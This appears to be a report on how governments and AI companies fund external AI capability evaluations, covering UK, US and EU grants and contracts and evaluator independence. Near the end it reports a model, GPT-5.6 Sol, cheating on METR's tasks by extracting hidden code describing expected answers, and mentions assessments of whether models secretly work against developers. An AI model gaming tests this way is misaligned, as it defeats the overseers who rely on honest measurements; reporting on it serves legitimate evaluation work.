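A large university can easily wait for that money, but a new team of two or three people usually needs savings, general support from a donor or a fiscal sponsor willing to lend. AISI said it might make one payment in advance in exceptional circumstances. Paying in arrears protects taxpayers against projects that never deliver, but it also favours established institutions, and many of the best evaluators are young nonprofits.

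### The two larger research programmes

AISI launched its first grant scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, with two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK. According to *Systemic AI Safety Grants scheme*, it offered up to £200,000 per project for research on protecting society from harms such as deepfakes and cyber-attacks, especially in healthcare, finance and energy. AISI chose 20 projects, so the grants totalled at most £4 million. AISI described model evaluation as only one part of this subject, so the scheme was a poor fit for building a benchmark.

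The Alignment Project is much larger. It awarded over £27 million to about 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each, with individual grants of up to £1 million. It funds research on making AI systems reliably act as their developers intend. Benchmark design was one of its research topics, but most of the others concerned preventing bad behaviour rather than measuring ability.

AISI shares the cost with other governments, foundations and companies. DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Grantees could also get computing time, advice from AISI's researchers and, if they had a commercial idea, money from private investors.

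The selection process was quick for a programme of this size. Applicants had six weeks to send an expression of interest, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) planned to reply one week after the deadline. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to write a full application with a research sponsor. AISI's *How to apply* lists the criteria as relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. A panel that did not include the applicant's sponsor made the final assessment, which reduces the risk that sponsors will approve projects because they helped to design them. Each outside funder could also score applications by its own criteria.

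### What the contracts buy

Under a contract, AISI decides what it wants tested and a supplier builds the test. The clearest example is a job that SpecOpsInc, a company in Seattle, had seven weeks to complete in the spring of 2025. AISI wanted realistic copies of company networks in which an AI agent would have to carry out a cyber-attack from beginning to end. According to DSIT's award notice (2025), the supplier had to provide:

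- networks that work with Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations
- tasks for an agent to attempt in them
- a worked solution to each task, to prove that it is possible
- a program that grades the agent's attempt
- results from human testers, with an estimate of the expertise each task requires.

The human results let AISI compare a model to a person of known skill, which is easier for a minister to understand than a percentage. DSIT also prohibited testing the tasks on any model that logs its use, which reduces the risk of contamination.

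DSIT bought chemistry and biology tests in a similar way. Its *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024) invited bids in August 2024 for a year's work, with an optional six-month extension. Find a Tender, the government's procurement website, lists a contract of the same value under which a supplier writes questions and marking schemes, and finds experts to answer the questions and grade models' answers. AISI gives detailed guidance on each item, so the supplier has little say in what the test measures.

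Other contracts pay for "human uplift studies", which compare how well people do a task with and without help from AI. DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies* describes a randomised trial to test whether language models can help non-experts do synthetic biology in a laboratory. Stotles' *Human Uplift Studies* names Imperial College Projects as the supplier.

In August 2025 DSIT hired Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, to supply people for about 20 uplift studies and 20 to 40 studies of how AI affects its users. DSIT (2025) expected each uplift study to involve an average of 200 people for about four hours each, or about 16,000 hours across all the uplift studies. Most of the other studies would involve about 1,000 people each.

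The government has bought evaluations since before AISI existed. In September 2023 the AI taskforce that became AISI gave the American security firm Trail of Bits six weeks to develop tests of hacking ability (DSIT, 2023). In October 2025 the government also hired SaferAI, a Paris-based organisation, to review how AISI assesses risk. It considered no other supplier, citing an "absence of competition for technical reasons" in its award notice (DSIT, 2025). That claim is a little surprising for a methods review, but very few organisations specialise in this work.

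| Work and supplier | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking evaluations (Trail of Bits) | £406,100 | DSIT |
| Laboratory trial in biology (Imperial College Projects) | £210,281 | Stotles |
| Chemistry and biology questions, grading and expert comparisons | £950,000 | Find a Tender |
| Running the fund for outside evaluations (Smarter Society) | £2,300,000 | DSIT |
| Simulated company networks (SpecOpsInc) | £999,600 | DSIT |
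| Research and evaluations on hacking and autonomy (Rethink Priorities UK) | £5,000,000 | DSIT |
| Participants for human studies (Prolific) | £5,000,000 | DSIT |
| Review of AISI's risk assessment methods (SaferAI) | £63,543 | DSIT |

The values are what DSIT agreed to, and actual spending may be lower.

### The Rethink Priorities contract

Rethink Priorities UK, the British arm of a research nonprofit, won its contract on 1 July 2025. The award equals the entire budget of the Challenge Fund. DSIT received 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations, according to its *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). It gave quality 70% of the marks, price 20% and "social value" (wider benefits such as jobs or training) 10%.

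With these weights, a bidder gains little by bidding low. If quality and price are each scored out of 100, a bidder who scores 10 points higher on quality gains 7 points in the final total, and a rival would need a 35-point lead on price to match that. This is sensible for research, where a badly designed test is worthless at any price, and it helps specialists compete with large consulting firms.

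DSIT first estimated the contract at £2.5 million and did not explain why the final value was twice as high. It also described the work publicly in very general terms, as "high quality research and evaluations" to support decision-makers, without giving a number of tests or a delivery date. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether £5 million was a good price. By contrast, the notice for the much smaller SpecOpsInc contract describes exactly what the supplier had to deliver.

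The government has continued to pay for testing since then, though not always through AISI. Its largest later contract in this area is for a Centre for AI Measurement, which DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) says will help create new tools for testing and evaluating AI systems. Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement* values the contract at £10.5 million before tax for the four years from April 2026. DSIT awarded it without competition and requires at least three research outputs a year. That is a low minimum for about £2.6 million a year, although the centre may well produce more.

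AISI's own newer contracts have less to do with capability testing. One, worth £348,959, pays for methods of monitoring AI risks in critical infrastructure (DSIT, 2026). Another went to Avella Security in the summer of 2026 for security staff and help running programmes (DSIT, *Continuation of Security Support Services*, 2026).

### Who can use each route

| Route | Who could apply |
|---|---|
| Bounty | Individuals and organisations |
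| Systemic Safety Grants | British research organisations, in some cases with foreign partners |
| Challenge Fund | Researchers at universities and nonprofits in any country |
| Alignment Project | Universities, start-ups, nonprofits and independent teams in any country |
| Contracts | Companies, nonprofits and universities' commercial arms, including foreign ones |

An independent researcher without an institution could get funding only through the bounty and the Alignment Project. A commercial evaluator could not apply to the Challenge Fund, but had a good chance of finding a suitable contract.

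Contracts are open to more kinds of organisation than grants, but they are harder to find. For the Rethink Priorities contract and several others, DSIT used a "dynamic purchasing system", which invites bids from a list of suppliers that have registered with the government in advance. DSIT does not have to advertise these contracts publicly, so an evaluator that hasn't registered may first hear about one after someone else has won it. For example, DSIT published the SpecOpsInc notice in June 2025, almost two months after the work was due to finish.

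Bidding is risky even when DSIT advertises a contract openly. For the chemistry and biology contract, it gave bidders one month, reserved the right to choose nobody, and would not pay any of their costs. An organisation with a bid-writing team can afford several failed bids, but a nonprofit with five researchers may lose a month of one person's time on each attempt.

Security rules are another obstacle. In January 2025 DSIT announced plans for a three-year, £19.5 million list of suppliers of advanced AI research. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025) would have required suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, a basic British security certificate, and to protect sensitive government material. DSIT said the list might not go ahead, and the Rethink Priorities and Prolific contracts used an older one. But the planned conditions are still a good guide to what a serious supplier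 should have in place.

### Who owns the results, and who can publish them?

Contracts give the government the most control. SpecOpsInc had to hand over the solution to every task, so AISI could run the tests on new models without hiring the company again. The tasks also lose much of their value if they become public, so a supplier may do excellent work that it can never show to a foundation or another customer. This makes it harder for a new evaluator to build a reputation. The evaluator should at least ask for permission to name the client and describe the work in general terms.

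Under the bounty, developers of scaffolds could either sell their software to AISI outright or license it and keep selling it to others, a choice that test suppliers seldom have.

Publishing is easier with a grant. Alignment Project applicants had to explain how they would share their findings. AISI uses a standard, non-negotiable agreement for the grants it funds, and successful applicants had one week to sign it. A researcher whose university has strict ownership or publication rules should read the agreement before applying. The project's other funders could set different terms.

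Some work for the AI Security Institute (AISI) has been published in full. AISI paid Epoch AI to interview AI researchers about the automation of AI research and how to measure it, and shared the study in August 2024. The argument for secrecy did not apply because publishing interviews does not harm later tests.

### What has the money produced?

The bounty is the hardest scheme to judge. DSIT published its notice on the £2.3 million fund six months after the contract ended, and did not give the number of tasks. In April 2025, AISI released RepliBench, a benchmark of the abilities an AI system would need to copy itself without permission. The bounty announcement had used self-replication as its main example. AISI did not credit the bounty, and it released RepliBench only about five weeks after the last date for bounty submissions, so work on the benchmark was probably already under way by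 then.

The grant programmes have mostly published numbers of projects, which don't measure quality. Most Alignment Project grants are also less than a year old. The Systemic Safety Grants have had longer to produce results, but even very good results would provide little evidence about funding capability tests, which was not the grants' main purpose.

AISI keeps buying similar work, which is the strongest evidence that the contracts are useful. It commissioned tests of hacking ability once in 2023, when it was still a taskforce, and twice in 2025, and the jobs grew from a six-week project to a £5 million partnership. Because AISI runs its own tests, it is better placed than most foundations to tell whether a supplier's tasks work. Repeat orders don't prove good value, though, because AISI also had a growing budget and few suppliers to choose from.

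### What is open in late 2026?

Researchers who want a grant from AISI have to wait. DSIT (2025) listed the Challenge Fund as closing on 1 August 2025. In February 2026 the government promised a second round of the Alignment Project for summer 2026, but AISI's page *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. AISI expects to run more academic grant programmes but has not said when or on what subjects, so evaluators can't rely on them when budgeting for 2027.

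*Budget Bytes* (2026), by the British technology trade association techUK, confirms that the autumn Budget gave AISI an additional £120 million, nearly twice its previous annual budget. The announcement did not specify how much of the money is for AISI's own staff and how much is for outside suppliers, or over how many years AISI will spend it. The same Budget set aside £165 million for a biosecurity programme, which may eventually need tests of what AI can do in biology.

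The buyer also changed in 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham dissolved DSIT and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*. By September the Cabinet Office was announcing AISI's appointments, including its new vice-chair in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Suppliers who only watch for DSIT's notices could miss new contracts.

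British companies could also enter a £100 million procurement competition that the government announced in September. One of its four challenges, run with the National Cyber Security Centre, is for technology that helps organisations understand and manage the risks of AI agents. ITPro's *Government launches AI competition to help UK firms improve public services* reports that smaller firms will keep the intellectual property they create and will get money upfront, because they often lack the cash reserves to compete for public contracts. A company that sells tools for testing agents might qualify, but a nonprofit that publishes benchmarks probably would not.

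## What do the United States, the European Union and other governments offer?

The United States and the European Union mainly buy evaluation work under contract. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has a small budget and an uncertain political future. Two orders for capability tests placed on its behalf in 2025 are together worth at most $5.1 million. The European Union's AI Office offered €9.08 million in one tender the same year, and American nonprofits won part of the work. Some American programmes offer a research partner, computing time or test data instead of money.

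### What CAISSI can do for an outside researcher

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute. CAISSI tests new models when their developers agree to it, and compares American systems with foreign ones. Its national security work in these evaluations is limited to unclassified work and focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

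NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a December 2025 call for experts, lists federal jobs, guest research positions and collaborations with nonprofits among the ways outsiders can take part, but not grants. The topics go well beyond dangerous capabilities and include the statistical validity of benchmarks, the reliability of AI models as graders, and trials of how much AI raises people's productivity. A university researcher with a salary could pursue any of these as a guest. An independent researcher who needs an income would have to take a job there or win a contract.

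Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a federal laboratory may contribute staff, facilities and equipment, but the law bars it from paying its partner. In March 2026 CAISI signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for analysing data that its owners need to protect. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), they will study how to evaluate AI when the model, the data or the benchmark has to remain confidential. For example, a hospital might have patient records that would make a very realistic test but that it cannot legally give to an AI company. With suitable software, the hospital and the company could run the test together and reveal only the scores.

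OpenMined has to fund its share of this research from other sources. An evaluator with general support can afford this, but one that depends on successive project grants probably can't. The main attraction is influence, because NIST intends to use the findings in voluntary standards and recommendations. A method that NIST recommends may spread much further than one that a small nonprofit publishes alone.

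### CAISSI's budget

CAISI's regular funding comes from the annual appropriations law. For fiscal 2026, which ended in September 2026, Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion and set out the sums for AI in an explanatory statement. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement as providing "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million was for CAISI. Section 4 of the act, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), gives the statement the same effect on how funds are allocated as a statement from a conference committee of both houses.

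The statement sets a minimum for NIST's AI work as a whole but only a maximum for CAISI, so NIST could have given the centre much less than $10 million and still complied.

CAISI also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising agencies' technology. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* therefore estimates its 2026 funding at about $15 million. (Transformer is a news site about AI, funded mainly by Coefficient Giving.) The loan probably explains why comparisons with Britain's AISI differ. Transformer reported in July that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding, while AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* said about eight times, counting only the $10 million CAISI has apart from the loan.

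The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee took up in June 2026, would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million. According to Transformer, some lawmakers wanted a sum closer to the $100 million in a broader draft bill, but a procedural rule kept them to the lower figure. Even $20 million would be less than a single year's philanthropic payment to Epoch AI. Meanwhile, the House spending bill for fiscal 2027 would cut NIST's research and measurement programmes by $119 million to $725 million, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce Justice Science and Related Agencies Summary*. Members of Congress had already asked the House's appropriators, in the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), to prioritise NIST and its AI testing.

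### What NIST has bought

#### Chemistry and biology tests

A specialist nonprofit can win government evaluation work against much larger organisations, as NIST's 2025 purchase of chemistry and biology evaluations shows. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) announced an open competition to develop or supply resources for testing the most advanced models. The winners were Battelle, a large research contractor; the consulting firm Deloitte; Frontier Design Group; Signature Science; and SecureBio, the nonprofit that also tested OpenAI's Astra model.

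Each winner received a "basic ordering agreement", which sets the terms for future work without promising any. When CAISSI needs a particular test, NIST issues an order for it under one of the agreements. The agreements initially ran for a year from 18 August 2025, and NIST could extend them by a year up to four times. The award notice from NIST (2025) gives a total ceiling of $3 million, and Signature Science (2025) also describes orders "under a $3M ceiling".

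If all five winners share that ceiling, as the wording suggests, an equal split over five years would give each $120,000 a year. NIST has committed about $332,000 to SecureBio alone, according to Federal Compass' *AI ASSESSING CHEMICAL AND BIOLOGICAL CAPABILITIES BOA*, so either the split is already uneven or NIST is spending faster than that. A winner may get a useful amount of work or very little, so hiring permanent staff based on the agreement would be unwise.

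Bidders also risked doing unpaid work for a contract that might never be awarded. When NIST announced the competition, it had not yet obtained the approvals it needed under President Trump's cost-cutting programme, and it warned that it might cancel and would not pay for work on bids. It then amended the request several times, changing the description of the work as late as 29 May, when it moved the deadline to 17 June. As with British contracts, this is hardest on small nonprofits without bid-writing staff.

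#### Hacking tests

Most evaluators could not bid for NIST's order for tasks that measure hacking ability, because it was open only to small businesses that already held one of NIST's contracts for cybersecurity and privacy support. Two of these businesses bid, and Analygence won the one-year order in September 2025, worth up to $2,095,338 (HigherGov, 2025).

HigherGov, a database of government contracts, estimates that the order pays for the equivalent of 13 full-time staff. That is about $161,000 per person, including overheads, or roughly a third of what AVERI budgets for each of its staff. The estimate may be wrong, but if it is close, the order would not pay for many people with the experience METR looks for. An evaluator that isn't on NIST's list could still offer to work as a subcontractor for a company that is.

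#### Model hosting

In early 2026 NIST looked for companies to host open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. CAISI wanted to test new models soon after their release, so the supplier had to set them up quickly. It also had to handle sudden increases in use and keep no record of the data, which reduces the risk of contamination.

This was a "sources sought" notice, which an agency uses to find out who could do a job before it asks for bids. Companies had until 10 March to respond, and Hansen, a reporter for the technology news site MeriTalk, wrote that NIST hoped to award a contract between April and June. The work suits a cloud computing company better than an evaluator. Smaller organisations still have a reason to answer such notices when the subject fits, because NIST said it would use the responses to decide whether to reserve the competition for small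 businesses.

### American grants, computing and data

NIST has also made at least one large grant for research on evaluation, awarding $6 million to Carnegie Mellon University in 2024 for a joint centre on testing and evaluating modern AI. The university lists education, finance, transport, energy and human services among the areas where it will try out new methods. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call left out most work of this sort. Because the award went to a single university, it helps other researchers only if they can join the centre's projects.

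The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university research outside medicine, received $8.75 billion for fiscal 2026. That included $30 million for the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing and data. A university group could use it to run a benchmark on many open-weight models. The group would still need another funder to pay the experts who write the tasks, which is often the largest cost of a difficult benchmark.

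In July 2026 NIST introduced the AI Technology Evaluation platform. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) described it as a source of exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. This could save an evaluator the cost of building a private test set, but the evaluator would have to accept NIST's choice of subjects.

### Political risk at CAISSI

CAISI had three leaders in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then. In May the Commerce Department took down an announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

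In June administration officials told CAISSI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They said that testing continued. NIST (2026) still released CAISSI's assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 17 July, but AP reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Officials may object less to assessments of Chinese models than to assessments of American ones, but one assessment is too little evidence to tell.

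Press reports also describe closer White House oversight of CAISSI. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. On 8 November AP wrote that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

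Some critics told AP they feared the administration might change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen. For an evaluator that sells tests to CAISSI, the added attention and money might partly make up for the interference, but a larger budget would not help a researcher whose main aim is to inform the public.

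Even when CAISSI can speak freely, its results may have little effect. Transformer reported that CAISSI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government's export controls took the model offline, but that the tests had little influence on the decision. No AI company or federal agency is legally required to follow CAISSI's advice. The system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several weaknesses found by Britain's AISI and none found by CAISSI. CAISSI may have reported others privately, so the comparison is better evidence of its low public profile than of the quality of its work.

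Political changes affect a supplier mostly through future orders. NIST has to pay for work it has already ordered, whoever runs CAISSI, but new managers can decline to extend an agreement or stop placing orders. If CAISSI stops publishing the results, a supplier also loses much of the benefit to its reputation.

### The European AI Office's tender

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task. Under the EU's AI Act, the office can evaluate these models, and the Commission can restrict a model's availability or ask a company to reduce a risk. An evaluator that works for the office may therefore supply evidence for a legal decision.

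In July 2025 the AI Office invited outside organisations to help with this work. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives the total value as €9,080,000, divided into six lots. Five of them cover types of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- cyber-attacks
- loss of human control over AI
- harmful manipulation of people
- "sociotechnical" risks, which depend on how people and institutions use AI.

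The sixth is for software, cloud computing support and methods for running tests, especially tests of AI agents.

The contractors for each type of risk first hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how AI could lead to harm and what level of ability would be too dangerous. In biology, for example, they might identify a laboratory step that stops most amateurs, and decide how much an AI model could help with that step before the risk became unacceptable. They then adapt existing public tests and build new ones to measure that help. They also write a standard procedure so that different people assess a model in the same way.

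The contractors also brief the AI Office regularly and carry out complex evaluations on demand, such as red-teaming or trials of how much AI helps a person do something dangerous. This part of the tender pays for retesting and work at short notice, which ordinary project grants rarely cover. The European Commission's *Technical Assistance for AI Safety* allows the amount of each service to vary between lots.

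#### Who won

FAR.AI leads the group that won the CBRN lot, with SecureBio and SaferAI as partners. The research institute GovAI, the consulting firm Nemesys Insights and the evaluation company Equistamp are subcontractors. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the work will take three years, and FAR.AI will also do red-teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot.

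For its part, SecureBio will reuse established tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, by fitting them into the Commission's system, and will write new ones where there are gaps (SecureBio, 2026). It will also measure how well human experts do on the tests. SecureBio already had its agreement with NIST, so two governments are now paying it for closely related work, and it can spread the cost of its specialist staff over both.

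The consulting firm Technopolis Group leads the work on sociotechnical risks, which began in January 2026 and will run until the end of 2028. Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO, the nonprofit Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Philanthropic funders concerned with catastrophic risks have largely not funded this area, so the lot is particularly useful to researchers who study more ordinary harms.

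METR has a contract to help the AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI. Epoch AI and Transluce also do paid work for the office.

#### How much each organisation gets

The average lot is worth about €1.5 million over three years, or roughly €500,000 a year. If the CBRN lot is of average size and its six organisations share the money equally, each will receive about €84,000 a year, though the leading partners will presumably receive more and the subcontractors less. These sums are small for organisations that compete with AI companies for staff. One salary at the top of METR's advertised range could use up most of an average lot's yearly budget.

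The contracts probably make sense only for organisations that already have suitable staff and tests. FAR.AI had raised more than $30 million from other funders, so it does not depend on the tender for its basic costs. A new group might have to subsidise the work, although a three-year contract with a regulator could help it persuade other funders to support it.

#### Who could take part

Not every contractor needs a European headquarters, as SecureBio is based in Massachusetts and METR in California. Small organisations can join a larger bidder and supply a single skill, as Equistamp does with evaluation engineering, but they need to find partners early. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reported the call on 17 July with a deadline of 25 August, less than six weeks later and during the European summer holidays. The Future of Life Institute's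 newsletter had described the tender before it opened, which gave its readers more time to form a group.

### How the offers compare

| | NIST's chemistry and biology agreements | NIST's research agreement with OpenMined | AI Office tender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About two months from deadline to award | Depends on negotiation | Between four and five months from deadline to start of work, for at least one lot |
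| Size | Up to $3 million in total, over up to five years | No payment to the partner | €9.08 million for six lots, over about three years |
| Eligibility | Open competition, including nonprofits | An organisation with its own funding and something NIST needs | Companies, nonprofits and research institutes, including American ones |
| Freedom to publish | Uncertain, given the limits on CAISSI's own reports | Good prospects, since the aim is to inform public guidance | New tests are private to the Commission |

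NIST's competition took about four and a half months from the first notice to the award, and the AI Office took roughly six months from opening its tender to the start of work. Both are within the three to seven months that Coefficient Giving typically takes. But a NIST winner earns nothing until it receives an order.

The AI Office offers the larger and more predictable sums, but Britain's £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities is worth more than half the combined value of the six European lots.

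Outsiders cannot check private tests, and this drawback is more serious for the AI Office's tests because the Commission might use the results against a company. The tender also pays contractors to adapt published tests, so an evaluator that relies on publications to attract donors can still use tests it has already published.

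## Can an evaluator take money or free access from the companies it tests?

Nearly all the well-known evaluators accept something from the AI companies whose models they test, even if it is only free use of those models. Some charge fees, while METR refuses company money but uses large numbers of free tokens. Fees and access that the company can take away both give an evaluator a reason to please the company, so the right to publish without the company's approval probably protects an assessment better than a ban on fees does.

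### What the companies give

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company pays for the work or covers the cost of using its models, and that payment never depends on the results. Epoch AI has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI as a paid consultant. FAR.AI also charges AI companies because, according to its *We are committed to transparency*, working for free would subsidise private firms. It gives discounts to nonprofits and public bodies.

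A company can also pay outsiders to develop tests. In July 2024 Anthropic invited proposals for evaluations of the dangerous capabilities covered by its safety policy, for broader measures of ability and safety, and for tools that make tests easier to build. Successful applicants could work with Anthropic's specialists, who know where existing tests fail. But Anthropic chose the topics and the winners, so it was unlikely to fund a test of something it preferred not to measure.

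In a pooled fund, several companies pay and a separate body chooses the grants. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started the AI Safety Fund through the Frontier Model Forum in October 2023. Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt and two foundations also contributed, and initial commitments came to just over $10 million. The fund's main purpose was to pay for new evaluations and red-teaming methods, and its later calls covered biosecurity and cybersecurity. At first the Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, ran the fund with advice from independent experts, company staff and experienced grantmakers. The Forum took over management in 2025.

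A researcher with a grant from this fund has less reason to please any one company than someone that company pays directly. However, the companies share some interests, such as avoiding strict regulation, and their industry body has run the fund since 2025. The fund is also small, with initial commitments of about 1% of what Anthropic alone now expects to spend on outside evaluation over five years.

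Much of the support does not appear as money in an evaluator's accounts. OpenAI is providing computing, devices and desks for Transluce's assessment. Anthropic gave a METR team work laptops and office space, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Early access to a model is also valuable because an evaluator needs it to publish results on launch day, when attention is highest.

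### The FrontierMath dispute

OpenAI paid Epoch AI to develop FrontierMath, but Epoch AI did not mention the funding when it published the benchmark in November 2024. It disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25% on it. Epoch AI's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was paying for the problems.

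In January 2025 Epoch AI explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was holding back but had not yet finished preparing. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems. So when OpenAI announced o3's score, outsiders could not compare it with a score on problems the company had never seen.

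No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke the agreement. Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10%. That version differed from the one OpenAI had tested and probably used less computing power, so the lower score isn't evidence of cheating. Keeping OpenAI's role secret did more harm than the payment, because readers who learned about it late had reason to wonder what else they had not been told.

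Epoch AI admitted that it should have insisted on being open with its contributors. When it built the harder Tier 4, again with OpenAI's money, it withheld 20 of the 50 problems from OpenAI. It now promises to disclose all industry sponsorship and data-access agreements, and it considers whether it will have full editorial independence before it accepts a client. Epoch AI still works with OpenAI, and their projects in 2026 include an audit of FrontierMath's data and a verifier for FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved maths problems.

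Unsolved problems partly avoid the original difficulty, because nobody can give the company that pays a solution that doesn't exist. But a company with early access to the verifier could have its model try thousands of answers before other companies start.

### Anthropic and Accenture

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place outside evaluators inside the company. Six days later Anthropic announced that Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, would lead a partnership to do this. Faculty will test models and their safeguards, and assess the models' alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend.

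Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in "building capacity in ...", according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), so this money is not Accenture's fee. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, but would prefer "pooled or government sources" in the long run. The deal is not exclusive, so Accenture can work for other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

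Accenture is so large that it hardly depends on this income. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. A nonprofit with 30 employees would depend much more on a client of that size.

Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a more serious problem. In December 2025 the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help businesses use Claude models. Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture professionals would be trained on Claude. If Faculty found that Claude was dangerous, its parent company, Accenture, could lose sales.

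On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that a "meaningfully independent" evaluator should not have other significant commercial business with AI companies, belong to one, or accept payment that depends on its findings. Accenture appears not to meet the first condition. Anthropic could address this by having a body outside both companies choose Faculty's assignments and receive its reports, although Faculty and the sales team would still have the same parent company.

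### METR's refusal, and its free tokens

METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it now also refuses gifts that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. In an earlier fundraising appeal, from about 2025, it was willing to accept donations from these employees if they were not senior decision-makers and if such donations made up less than half of its funding.

The stricter rule removes an obvious conflict of interest. An employee who owns shares in an AI company could lose a lot of money if an evaluator's report delayed a product. But METR cannot easily apply the rule to money from a pooled fund, to which an employee may have donated without choosing the recipient.

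OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given METR access to models and free tokens. METR uses the tokens for evaluations and for its general research and engineering. An evaluator should not have to pay to test a company's model, just as an accountant doesn't pay to see a client's books. But tokens for unrelated research are closer to a donation, because without them METR would have to buy the same computing or do less research.

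If an evaluator spends $10 million a year in cash and uses free tokens that would otherwise cost $5 million, companies provide a third of its total resources even if they give it no cash. METR calls its free tokens "significant" but doesn't give their value, so outsiders cannot make this calculation for METR. It did list free model access among its conflicting incentives in the earlier appeal. Publishing the value of the tokens from each company every year would be an easy improvement.

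### How companies can influence an evaluator without paying

#### Access and information

An evaluator paid by a company may lose work if it criticises that company. CNBC quoted Suresh Venkatasubramanian asking what happens to an auditor after an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" An unpaid evaluator that criticises a company may not get access to its next model.

A company also chooses what information to share. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure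 and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

METR did not consider either number a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other models in software and research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI progress and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR took no payment, but its conclusion depended partly on the company's own evidence.

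#### The scope of an assessment

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. The agreements cover assessments of how OpenAI's models behave and whether its safeguards work, rather than what tasks the models can do. The terms still matter to capability evaluators because they may soon receive similar offers.

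An evaluator can answer its assigned question honestly and still miss the company's most serious problem. OpenAI limited METR's first assessment to one large training run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that this was less than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

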